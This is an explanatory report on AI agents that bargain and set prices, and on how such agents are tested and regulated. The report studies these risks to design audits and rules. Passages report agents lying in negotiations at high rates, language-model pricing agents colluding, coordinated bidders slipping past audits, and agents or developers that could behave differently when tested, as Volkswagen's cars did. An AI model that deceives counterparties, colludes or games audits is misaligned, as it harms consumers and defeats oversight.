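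Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants learned which market was real only after a survey. It was one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then met to hand over the goods.

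| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 less | 0.015 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. The effect on the chance of a sale is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The price effects are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

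The price estimates compare sales of the same item across the four markets. They are less reliable than the estimate for the number of deals, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but the agents chose whom to trade with. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, the price estimates may overstate how much better they bargained.

### When both sides upgrade

The two price effects almost cancel. Compared with a sale between two Haiku agents, the price is $2.68 higher if only the seller has Opus and $2.45 lower if only the buyer has it. If both have it, the price is 23 cents higher, assuming the effects add up. Suppose the better model costs each operator an extra dollar per deal, paid to the model's developer. The operators would then face another prisoner's dilemma. Each would gain by upgrading, whatever the other did, but if both upgraded, the seller would be 77 cents worse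 off than if neither had, and the buyer $1.23 worse off.

Agents may also be competing partly for the same deals. The real market produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199, and only one of those three was all-Opus. These totals give no sign that better models created more trade overall, so some of Opus users' extra deals may have been ones that Haiku users missed.

### Losing without noticing

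Participants with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. All participants rated the fairness of their deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction, also rated on a seven-point scale, was about 0.2 points higher with Opus, but the difference was not significant.

Anthropic also showed people what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets and asked them to rank the four bundles. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher.

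This doesn't establish that people are indifferent. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be significant. Even if 70% of all such users preferred what Opus got them, a survey of this size would detect it only about half the time. The 11 weren't necessarily mistaken, either, because having the right things in a bundle may matter more to someone than a few dollars.

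Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books for staff in six offices, suggests that results depend heavily on whether an agent chooses what its owner wants. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with the owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their owners, and less because of how they traded.

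So an operator's satisfaction can show whether the agent bought something the operator wanted, but it is a poor guide to whether another agent would have got a better price. The seller of the bike normally sees one offer of $38 and never learns about the $65. Anthropic had 782 deals, many of them repeat sales of the same item, and the effect on sellers' prices was still only moderately clear. The average participant in the real market took part in about five deals. A company that makes thousands of similar purchases could split them randomly between two models and compare the prices, but a household can't.

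### Larger gaps and other developers

Project Deal's participants were volunteers from one company selling spare belongings to colleagues. One of them asked for an agent that would come across as nice and "not a haggler". The stakes were small, every agent ran on a model from the same developer, and nobody had trained an agent to take advantage of the others. Firms with more money at stake would have more reason to train agents that way. Simulated negotiations cover more models and larger sums, but no goods change hands.

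Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over electronics, cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. To measure the effect of a mismatch, they used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones, and looked at 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Compared with deals between two strong agents, weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less.

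The percentages for sellers are relative to the price, so the percentage loss of profit is larger. If the wholesale cost were 80% of the price that two strong agents agree on, a 14% lower price would cut the seller's profit by about 70%. The choice of model also generally mattered more for sellers than for buyers. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on which model sold to a GPT-3.5 buyer, but by only 2.6 points depending on which model bought from a GPT-3.5 seller.

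In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller that makes a product for 30 negotiates with a buyer that resells it for 60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds, or both get nothing. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit when two OpenAI models of different strength played each role.

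| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The stronger model gets a larger share in either role, as in Project Deal. Again, upgrading both sides changes little, with the buyer's share falling from 41.9% to 37.9%. But better models can also increase the total profit. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the three flagships achieved 98.9% of the highest possible joint profit on average, compared with 91.0% for the three weakest models. These agents had to choose a sensible quantity as well as a price, so there was more to gain from competence than in the sale of a used bike.

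Buying a flagship model didn't guarantee a good share of the profit. When flagships from the three companies negotiated with each other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept an average of 48% of the profit as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27%. Liang and Xu conclude that capability alone doesn't determine who gains. However, they only paired models from different developers when both were flagships, so this result doesn't show a clearly weaker model beating a stronger one.

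Qwen3-Max also shows that an in-house test can be misleading. When it negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got 91% of the profit, but as a buyer against Gemini 3 Pro, it got 61%. The copy was a weak seller, so a company that ran only the in-house test might think it had found an exceptional buying agent.

### What instructions can change

An operator with a weaker model may not be able to make up for it with better instructions. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on the chance of a sale, the price received or the price paid. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. This comparison is weaker than the one between models, because participants chose their own instructions. In Project Swap, Anthropic repeated each market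 dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected the outcome of negotiations more than the instructions did.

Other instructions had large effects. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each side's profit shrank with every extra round. In negotiations between the two OpenAI models, the buyer's share was about 67% when the buyer's profit shrank by 10% a round and the seller's by 60%, and about 26% when these rates were reversed. An instruction to haggle hard mostly changes an agent's manner, whereas a stated rate of loss changes what the agent is trying to maximise, much as a false production cost does. An operator could therefore gain by telling its agent that delay reduces its profit less than it really does. The experiment probably overstates this gain, because both agents knew both rates, and a rival would normally have to infer the operator's rate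 from its agent's offers.

Carefully written instructions may also help an agent more than telling it to be tough. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for agents, which then negotiated with each other over 180,000 times. According to MIT Sloan, the overall winner told their agent to prepare rigorously and reason step by step. Another successful entrant told their agent to build rapport like a therapist, then use what it had learned to get as much as possible from the deal.

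Extra software can also narrow the gap between weaker and stronger models. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models in business-school negotiation exercises, with and without added components that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. When every agent had these components, ERNIE-4.5 rose from 12th place to 7th in negotiations over several issues, while the leading models improved only slightly.

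The same tests suggest that strong bargainers can be hard for rivals to trust. Judges of the transcripts put the lie rate at about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2, though xAI's models lied much less often.

### A small share or a real loss

A side can get less than the other from a deal and still be better off than with no deal. PieArena defines a side's surplus as its payoff from the deal minus its walk-away value, the payoff it can secure if the talks fail. Its share is its surplus divided by the total surplus for both sides.

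Suppose the owner of the folding bike would accept no less than $30 and the buyer would pay up to $80. The total surplus is $50 at any price in between. At $65 the seller gets 70% of it. At $38 the seller gets only 16%, but is still $8 better off than keeping the bike. A sale at $25 would leave the seller $5 worse off than keeping the bike, and so worse off than with no agent.

Weak agents sometimes agree to deals that lose them money. Liang and Xu told every agent to reject such contracts, yet one side or the other accepted one in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagships. Most of the losses involved two older models that don't reason before answering. In about four fifths of the cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

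In the tests by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, buyer agents running on Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases, and seller agents running on it sold below cost in 7.9%. These rates are partly due to deliberately difficult tests, in which some budgets were too low for any deal that respected both sides' limits. Stronger models did better, but the best bargainers weren't always the best at staying within their limits. OpenAI's o3, the strongest bargainer overall, exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900.

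Liang and Xu recommend having separate software check the profit on each deal before the operator is committed. This check would catch many losses, but it can't increase an operator's small share of the gains, and it works only if the operator has entered the right walk-away value. The operator's budget is often the wrong value to use. In the shopping tests, some agents with generous budgets revealed them early, and sellers then pushed the price above the ordinary retail price. These deals were within budget, but a buyer who could have paid the retail price elsewhere would still have lost money.

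A capable agent can make the same kind of mistake if it knows too little about its owner. In Project Deal's real market, where every agent ran on Opus, one employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to the one the employee already had.

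## Testing and regulating agents whose training is private

The employee who ended up with two snowboards knew what instructions the agent had, but rival operators, customers and regulators usually don't. They can watch an agent and sometimes test it, but they can't see its training data or objective. From its behaviour alone, they can still learn how it performs with unfamiliar partners and whether its past prices made sense for a firm competing independently.

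### Tests with unfamiliar partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) starts with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether they will be the majority on the road or a small minority among human drivers and rivals' cars. Melting Pot tests agents for both situations.

Each test scenario combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the game world (its map, objects and rules), and developers may train agents in it as much as they like. The background population is a set of other players that the testers train and keep from developers until the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that this isolates the effect of unfamiliar players, because the agents being tested already know the game world.

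The first version had more than 80 scenarios in 21 substrates. In resident mode, the agents being tested outnumber the background players. In visitor mode, they are the minority and often have to learn the majority's conventions. A universalization test fills every place with copies of one agent to see what happens if everyone behaves the same way.

An agent's raw result is the average total reward of the tested agents, leaving out the background players. Leibo and colleagues then rescale it:

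score = (agent's result − worst result) / (best result − worst result)

The worst and best results come from all the agents tried in that scenario, including one that acts at random and an "exploiter" that trains on the test scenario itself. If the worst agent averages 10 points and the best 50, an agent that averages 30 scores 0.5. It is halfway between the worst and best agents tried, which may be far from halfway to the best possible play.

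Since the background players' rewards don't count, an agent can score well at their expense. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much the background players earn and how equally they share it. An agent's own score can conflict with the background players' earnings, so an agent that benefits rivals could serve its own operator poorly. In the stag hunt and another coordination game, some agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward did about as well in training as selfish versions of the same algorithms, but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors exploited them. Across the games, however, background players usually earned more alongside the group-minded agents.

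Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025). Their 2024 contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed on the code around it, such as memory and planning. The agents haggled over fruit, chose pubs with friends, organised strikes, negotiated an alliance between villages and played games like the prisoner's dilemma on a reality show. The final tests used 14 scenarios the teams had not seen.

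The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 for each scenario's lowest possible score to 1 for its highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the final ones.

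The 0.426 figure is out of date as a measure of what agents can do. Current models are far stronger than Gemma 2, and the programs that Chirra and colleagues collected from recent coding agents worked well with partners they had not been paired with before. The drop between practice and final tests is more relevant to operators, because it shows how much an in-house score can overstate an agent's performance.

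### Why passing doesn't certify an agent

An agent that behaves badly with one in ten of the partners it could meet still has a 23% chance (0.9¹⁴) of behaving well with all 14 partners that a tester picks at random. To be 95% confident that an agent behaves badly with fewer than one partner in a hundred, the tester would need to try it with 299 random partners and see no bad behavior.

Even that assumes future partners resemble the ones in the test. Rival operators will retrain their agents, and some may design them to exploit the tested agent. The Go program KataGo beat nearly every opponent until researchers trained an agent solely to beat it. A tester can train such attackers too, but a better attacker might still find a weakness that the tester's attackers missed.

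No finite set of test partners can cover every situation an agent might face. A rival station that chooses among ten prices each day can produce ten billion different price sequences in ten days. An agent that reacts to earlier prices could undercut normally after every tested sequence and stop competing after an untested one. Testing with unfamiliar partners can therefore find bad agents and compare good ones, but a guarantee requires something else, such as a proof about a simple policy or a limit on what the agent may do.

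### Auditing prices from a seller's records

Regulators may not need to predict behaviour if they can check it as it happens. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that tests whether a seller has low swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. For each period, the seller records:

- the probability with which its algorithm would choose each possible price
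- the price it actually charged
- the quantity it sold

The regulator needs a range that contains the seller's cost, but doesn't need the algorithm's code, its training data or any records from rivals.

The earlier example of two petrol stations can illustrate how the audit works. Drivers buy 1,000 litres a day from the cheaper station, or 500 from each if prices are equal. Station B charges 4 cents a litre above its cost every day. Station A's agent charges 4 cents above cost on 85% of days and tries 1, 2 and 3 cents on 5% of days each.

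1. The auditor estimates what A would have sold at each price. For 3 cents, it divides the sales on each 3-cent day by the 5% probability of choosing that price, and counts every other day as zero. Each 3-cent day then counts as 20,000 litres, which averages out to the correct 1,000 litres a day.
2. For each price A charged, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most. Here it is always 3 cents, which would have earned A 30 euros a day instead of its average of 20. A's regret is 10 euros a day.
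3. The auditor repeats this for every cost in the plausible range and keeps the lowest regret.
4. It adds a margin of error, which is larger if the agent rarely tried some prices. The seller passes if the total is at most twice a target level.

If the target is 2 euros and the regulator knows A's cost, A fails. But suppose the regulator doesn't know the cost, and A's petrol could plausibly cost 2 cents a litre more than it does. At that higher cost, A would earn 10 euros a day by adding either 3 or 4 cents, so the high price looks like a best response. A's regret falls to 1.50 euros, all of it from A's experiments, and with enough data A passes.

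A pass means that, for some plausible cost, the seller's prices were close to the best reply to the market it faced. If every seller passes at its true cost, prices approach a correlated equilibrium, which in this market puts them only slightly above cost. A single seller's pass doesn't show that prices are low.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. With four prices, each chosen at least 5% of the time, the formula gives about 36 million price changes for 95% confidence and the same 2-euro target. At one change every five minutes, that would take nearly 350 years. This is a worst-case bound, and fewer changes would often be enough. Even so, the method suits busy online marketplaces better than petrol stations.

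The original audit also requires the algorithm to try every price. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this requirement by assuming the worst about prices the seller never tried. For instance, they assume that the seller would have won the whole market with any price below the lowest it has charged. This puts the burden of proof on the seller, and an honest seller that never experiments may fail the audit.

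### Harmful outcomes that still pass

Uncertainty about costs can let a seller pass a test it would otherwise fail. The 2025 paper simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20. They usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, while the most profitable competitive equilibrium had prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At its true cost, the first seller had an estimated regret of about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. If the regulator accepted that the cost might be 0.30, the estimate fell to 0.003 and the seller passed. The car wash owners who entered false costs would benefit in the same way. Sellers can also pass while ignoring information that would have led them to charge less.

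Auditing only some sellers leaves another gap. In the earlier example of a station that sets its price by lottery, that station would fail an audit but the rival that learns from it would pass, so the regulator has to audit both.

The audit also covers only one run of an algorithm. An owner could toss a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and would pass if the competitive one came up. Hartline, Wang and Zhang accept this limitation because data from one run can't show what the other program would have done.

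Agents built on the same model raise a different problem. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider bidders whose individual bids look normal but tend to be high or low at the same time. If two bidders each bid at random between 0 and 1, the higher bid averages 2/3 when they bid independently but only 1/2 when their bids always match, so the auctioneer loses a quarter of its revenue. In the paper's model, any test that uses only one bidder's records flags coordinated bidders exactly as often as honest ones. The researchers argue that a regret audit can also miss the coordination, because a threshold lenient enough to pass honest but erratic bidders also passes coordinated ones.

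Xu and colleagues tested 20 language models and found that the unexplained parts of bids had a correlation of 0.053 between two differently instructed copies of one model, and almost zero between different models. This correlation is weak, so the tests are better evidence that the mechanism exists than that it does much harm. They suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market. In one cryptocurrency auction market, tracing 40 bidding identities to 23 operators more than tripled a standard measure of concentration.

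### Logs, a running copy and the training process

Logs show how an agent behaved with real rivals and customers, but not how it would have responded to something that never happened, such as a price cut by a rival.

An auditor with a running copy can create that situation, as Tran and Yu did when they forced one agent to cut its price. But their method requires copies of every agent in the market, so one operator's consent isn't enough. Hartline, Long and Zhang note that a pricing algorithm may have too many possible inputs for an auditor to test more than a small fraction of them, and that a developer could hide collusion from the test. They cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A copy also becomes outdated if the deployed agent keeps learning.

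Access to the training process could reveal things an agent's behaviour doesn't show, such as a false cost or the rivals it practised against. That would help show whether the owner intended the result. It still wouldn't be enough to predict how the agent behaves, since agents Tran and Yu trained in the same way responded differently to price cuts. Reading the code is often less useful, because a neural network's code gives little idea of what it will do. Expert inspection is also expensive and can expose trade secrets.

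An auditor would learn most by using the training records to decide what to test, running the tests on a copy of the agent, and checking logs to see whether the deployed agent behaves like the copy. Outsiders seldom have access to all three unless a law requires it or the operators offer it.

### Competition law when no one agreed

The main American law against price-fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two owners who train their agents separately and never communicate may not have made any such arrangement. Hartline, Long and Zhang explain that recent court decisions require an express agreement. In 1993 the Supreme Court said that tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high by recognising their shared interests, is "not in itself unlawful". Similar prices can support a case only together with other evidence that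 the firms did not act independently.

Courts have a practical reason for this. Judge Stephen Breyer wrote in 1988 that such pricing is undesirable but that a workable remedy is close to impossible, since a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. The regret audit partly solves this problem for software, because a seller can meet the audit's standard whatever its rivals do.

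European Union law is somewhat broader. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so firms can break it by knowingly cooperating without a formal deal. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, Lithuanian travel agencies used a booking system whose administrator announced a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume agencies had taken part if they knew of the announcement and hadn't distanced themselves from it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm can't escape liability by leaving its prices to an algorithm. But EU law lets each firm adapt to its competitors' observed behavior, so two separately trained agents that only watch each other's prices would probably be lawful in Europe too.

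### Rules for shared pricing software

Recent American cases and laws mostly concern competitors that use the same vendor. A vendor that receives data from two competing petrol stations and recommends prices to both can coordinate them directly, and a court can examine its contracts and data flows. Separately trained agents have no such link, even if they charge the same prices.

The federal case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, was of the first kind. The Justice Department alleged that the software relied on landlords' confidential data. Mondaq reports that under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software may not use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents, and any such data used to train RealPage's models must be at least 12 months old. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) reports that a monitor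 will oversee the company for three years. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), the settlement included no fine or finding of wrongdoing and required court approval. The settlement is unusual because it restricts how a company trains a pricing model, but it would not address petrol stations that learn from the prices on each other's signs.

Sharing a vendor isn't illegal in itself. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests claimed that Las Vegas hotels had inflated room rates by licensing the same software. They argued that the hotels had conspired with each other and that their separate licences together restrained trade (Inside Class Actions, 2025). A lower court rejected both claims. The guests dropped the conspiracy claim on appeal, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the other in August 2025. Baker McKenzie (2025) summarises the ruling as requiring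 more for liability than competitors independently adopting similar pricing tools. Law360 reports that on April 20, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the ruling stands but isn't binding nationwide.

California's law goes further, but it still applies only where there is an agreement or coercion. Since January 1, 2026, *AB 325* has barred anyone from using or supplying a "common pricing algorithm" under an agreement or conspiracy that restrains trade, and from coercing someone to adopt the algorithm's recommendations. The definition covers any method "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to influence a price (quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke). The data can be public, according to Alston & Bird (2025). Morgan Lewis (2025) reports that legislators dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that rely on confidential competitor data.

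The law also makes it easier to bring a case. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a complaint has to make a conspiracy plausible but need not include facts that tend to exclude independent action. Paul, Weiss points out that the law does not affect proprietary tools. It is less clear how the law treats two stations that give different instructions to the same commercial language model and let it read the other's prices. The model might count as a common pricing algorithm, but neither owner would seem to break the law without an agreement or coercion.

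New York's law applies only to residential rents (Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, *AB 325 and SB 763*). It targets software that combines data from several landlords to recommend rents. A federal court had blocked part of the law by early November 2026. PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) describes the ruling as a constitutional complication for wider efforts to police automated pricing. As of December 2026, therefore, the American rules apply much more easily to shared software than to separate agents.

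### Conduct, algorithms or outcomes

The case for regulating conduct, such as agreements and data sharing, is that operators know what to avoid and courts know what evidence to look for. The main objection is that such rules miss agents that learn to keep prices high on their own, even though customers pay the same as they would if the operators had agreed to fix prices.

Regulating algorithms could prevent harm before it happens. Hartline recommends requiring pricing algorithms to have vanishing swap regret. A regulator could instead limit the information that algorithms use. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) supports this approach, finding that collusion depends strongly on which information the algorithms use to set prices. However, an algorithm that is harmless with one rival can be harmful with another. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows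 that if the first firm in a market uses a learning algorithm with no swap regret, the next firm has a strong incentive to choose a pricing strategy that keeps prices high for both. Approving algorithms one at a time would miss this. A rule for every seller would catch it, but would also have to cover sellers who set one price by hand and never change it.

Regulators who judge outcomes don't need to prove an agreement or inspect an algorithm. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tested a penalty, modelled on expected damages, for language-model agents that charged more than the Nash price. It was heaviest while prices stayed high and shrank as they returned towards the competitive level. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) suggests the gentler approach of giving legal protection to algorithms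 that pass statistical tests on real data.

The main objection to regulating outcomes is that a regulator has to know what a competitive outcome would be. If it underestimates a seller's cost, it punishes an honest firm, and if it overestimates the cost, it lets a high price pass. Requiring pricing software to log the cost its owner enters would narrow the range of plausible costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang suggest this for algorithms supplied by third parties. The regulator would still have to check the logged cost against the owner's invoices.

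## Disclosure, mediators and binding agreements

Without waiting for a regulator, operators who want to rely on each other's agents can show each other their code, let a neutral party act for them, sign contracts that change what their agents earn, or train the agents together. Each option has a drawback, and operators who disclose their code give up its secrecy.

### Programs that read each other

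In a program game, each operator submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither operator could gain by submitting a different one. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) explains the idea with a prisoner's dilemma that has the same payoffs as the petrol stations' game. Each station gets 3 if both hold their prices and 1 if both undercut. If only one undercuts, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The stations play only once, so neither can punish the other later.

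The simplest cooperative program holds its price if the other program is an exact copy of it and undercuts otherwise. If both owners submit it, both stations hold. An owner who submits anything else faces a rival that undercuts, and gets at most 1. But a single extra comment in one station's code would start a price war, and companies that develop their software separately won't have identical code.

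A more robust program holds 1% of the time regardless of what its rival would do. The other 99% of the time, it simulates how the rival's program would act against it and copies that action. Suppose both stations use this program.

1. A's program usually starts by simulating B's program.
2. The simulated B program usually starts by simulating A's program, and so on.
3. The chain ends when one of the simulated programs holds without looking. This takes 100 runs on average.
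4. Every program in the chain copies the one after it, so A holds. B holds for the same reason.

If B's owner instead submits a program that always undercuts, A's program holds only 1% of the time and B averages 1.03. If B's program holds with probability p against A's, B averages 1.03 + 1.97p, so B does best by holding every time. The two programs don't need identical code, but 100 runs per decision could be expensive if each run uses a large language model.

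*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that rely on proofs instead of simulations. One of them holds only if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that its rival will hold against it. When this program meets its own copy, a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both hold if the length limit is high enough, even though each copy's decision depends on the other's. Unlike the program that simulates its rival, this one never holds against a rival that undercuts.

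Two programs that always undercut are also in equilibrium, so readable code allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. Nobody can yet prove such things about a large neural network. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests using language models to interpret another agent's policy approximately. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for such games. Some of the strategies were cooperative and others deceptive, so a reader of the code may still have to watch for deception.

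### Learning with a transparent rival

In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) tested whether learning agents would find a cooperative program by themselves. Each agent could predict how its rival would act against it. Its policy consisted of four probabilities: how often it used its prediction, how often it cooperated without one, how often it cooperated after predicting cooperation, and how often it cooperated after predicting defection. The payoffs were ten times those of the petrol stations.

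Naive learners, which treat the rival as fixed, ended up always defecting. Hutter then started them close to the program that simulates and copies its rival, so that they used their predictions about 95% of the time. They cooperated for a few hundred learning steps, then began to cooperate less. Against a rival that almost always copies, an agent earns slightly more by cooperating without using its prediction, because copying the rival's occasional defections sets off further retaliation. Both agents therefore learned to use their predictions less often. An agent has less reason to cooperate when its rival isn't using predictions, so defection returned.

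Agents using LOLA, which accounts for the rival's next learning step, kept cooperating for all 1,000 steps. They also learned to cooperate from random starting points, and averaged about 29 of the 30 points available from full cooperation.

Transparency helped less in the game of chicken, where each agent lost 30 points in a crash. A LOLA agent that planned as if its rival's learning steps were three times their real size averaged 33 points against one that used the real size, which averaged about 10. An operator therefore has a reason to choose the more aggressive agent. When both operators chose it, their agents averaged about 21 points each, although each would have got 30 if both had swerved.

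### Whether the disclosed program is the one that runs

Suppose station A's owner publishes the program that simulates and copies its rival, but deploys one that always undercuts. B's program simulates the published version and holds its price, so A earns 4 and B earns nothing.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each operator can replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the rival, the only outcomes of equilibria without randomisation are those of the ordinary game. The petrol stations therefore both undercut, as they would without disclosure. The same problem arises when the rival can test the agent but not see inside it, unless the agent can't tell a test from a real deal.

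The operators could ask a neutral host to run the programs they have disclosed. The host would also have to control each agent's instructions and data, since the same language model can set high or low prices depending on what its owner gives it. The host would have to inspect an agent again after any retraining, and both operators would have to trust the host with their code.

Disclosing first is risky too, because it gives the rival a program to practise against. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a gradual approach modelled on disarmament, in which operators take turns removing options from their agents and check each other's latest step before taking the next. In some games, no sequence of steps leads to a good outcome that both sides would stick to, and it can be very hard to compute whether such a sequence exists.

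### Mediators that change the choice of agent

A neutral party can also change the game without revealing anyone's code. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, apply this to the game in which operators choose their agents. They call the neutral party a mediator. It could be the platform where the agents meet.

In the paper's main example, two agents bargain over a contract. Operator 1 chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one. Operator 2 has the same choice and also decides whether to give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the bargaining more efficient but shifts bargaining power to operator 2. Payoffs are listed with operator 1's first.

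| | 1: expensive | 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **2: expensive** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **2: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **2: expensive, tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **2: cheap, tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Operator 1 does best with the cheap model, and operator 2 does best with the cheap model and the tool, whatever the other does. They each earn 3.90 this way, although both would earn more with expensive models and no tool.

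If the platform bans the tool, both operators still choose cheap models, and their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. Madmon and Tennenholtz count this as an improvement because the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. But operator 2 loses 0.05, so it would reject the ban unless operator 1 compensated it. Operator 1 gains 0.72, so it could do that and still be better off. A fee of 0.06 for using the tool would work as well as a ban, and nobody would end up paying it.

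Bans and fees require a platform that controls which tools the agents can use, but some mediators need no such power. In another of the paper's examples, two operators choose whether their agents negotiate in ordinary language or in structured messages. They earn 5 and 3 if both choose ordinary language, 3 and 5 if both choose structured messages, and −2 each if their choices differ. As with the shared coin toss in chicken, a mediator can pick a format at random and recommend it to both. Each then averages 4, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation.

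### Mediators that act for those who opt in

Operators give up more when they let a mediator act for them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested mediators that announce their plans in advance and then choose actions for everyone who delegates. For the petrol stations, a suitable plan is to hold the price for both if both delegate, and to undercut the other station if only one delegates.

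| | B delegates | B holds | B undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A holds** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A undercuts** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A never earns less by delegating than by undercutting or holding, and it earns more if B delegates too. Both stations can therefore delegate in equilibrium and earn 3 each. The stations can also both undercut without the mediator in equilibrium, because a station gains nothing by delegating alone.

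Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play four dilemmas of this kind against one another. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 without help, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with payment contracts, which the models themselves proposed and voted on. Some of the shortfall with mediators came from weaker models, which didn't delegate consistently even when a good mediator was available. In a simulation where models that earned more gradually replaced the others, the averages with mediators and with contracts both rose to almost 1.

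The experiment's software always carried out the mediator's plan. In a real market, the operators would have to hand over control of their prices, or the mediator would need a way to stop a station from delegating and then undercutting.

### Contracts that change the payoffs

Under a payment contract, operators keep control of their agents but put money at stake. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied learning agents that can agree to make payments to each other based on their later actions. In the paper's example, an agent that defects pays the other 1.5. The same contract would change the petrol stations' payoffs as follows.

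| | B holds | B undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **A undercuts** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If both undercut, the payments cancel out. Each station now does better by holding, whatever the other does, and any payment above 1 would have this effect. Both stations have a reason to sign, because they would earn only 1 each without the contract.

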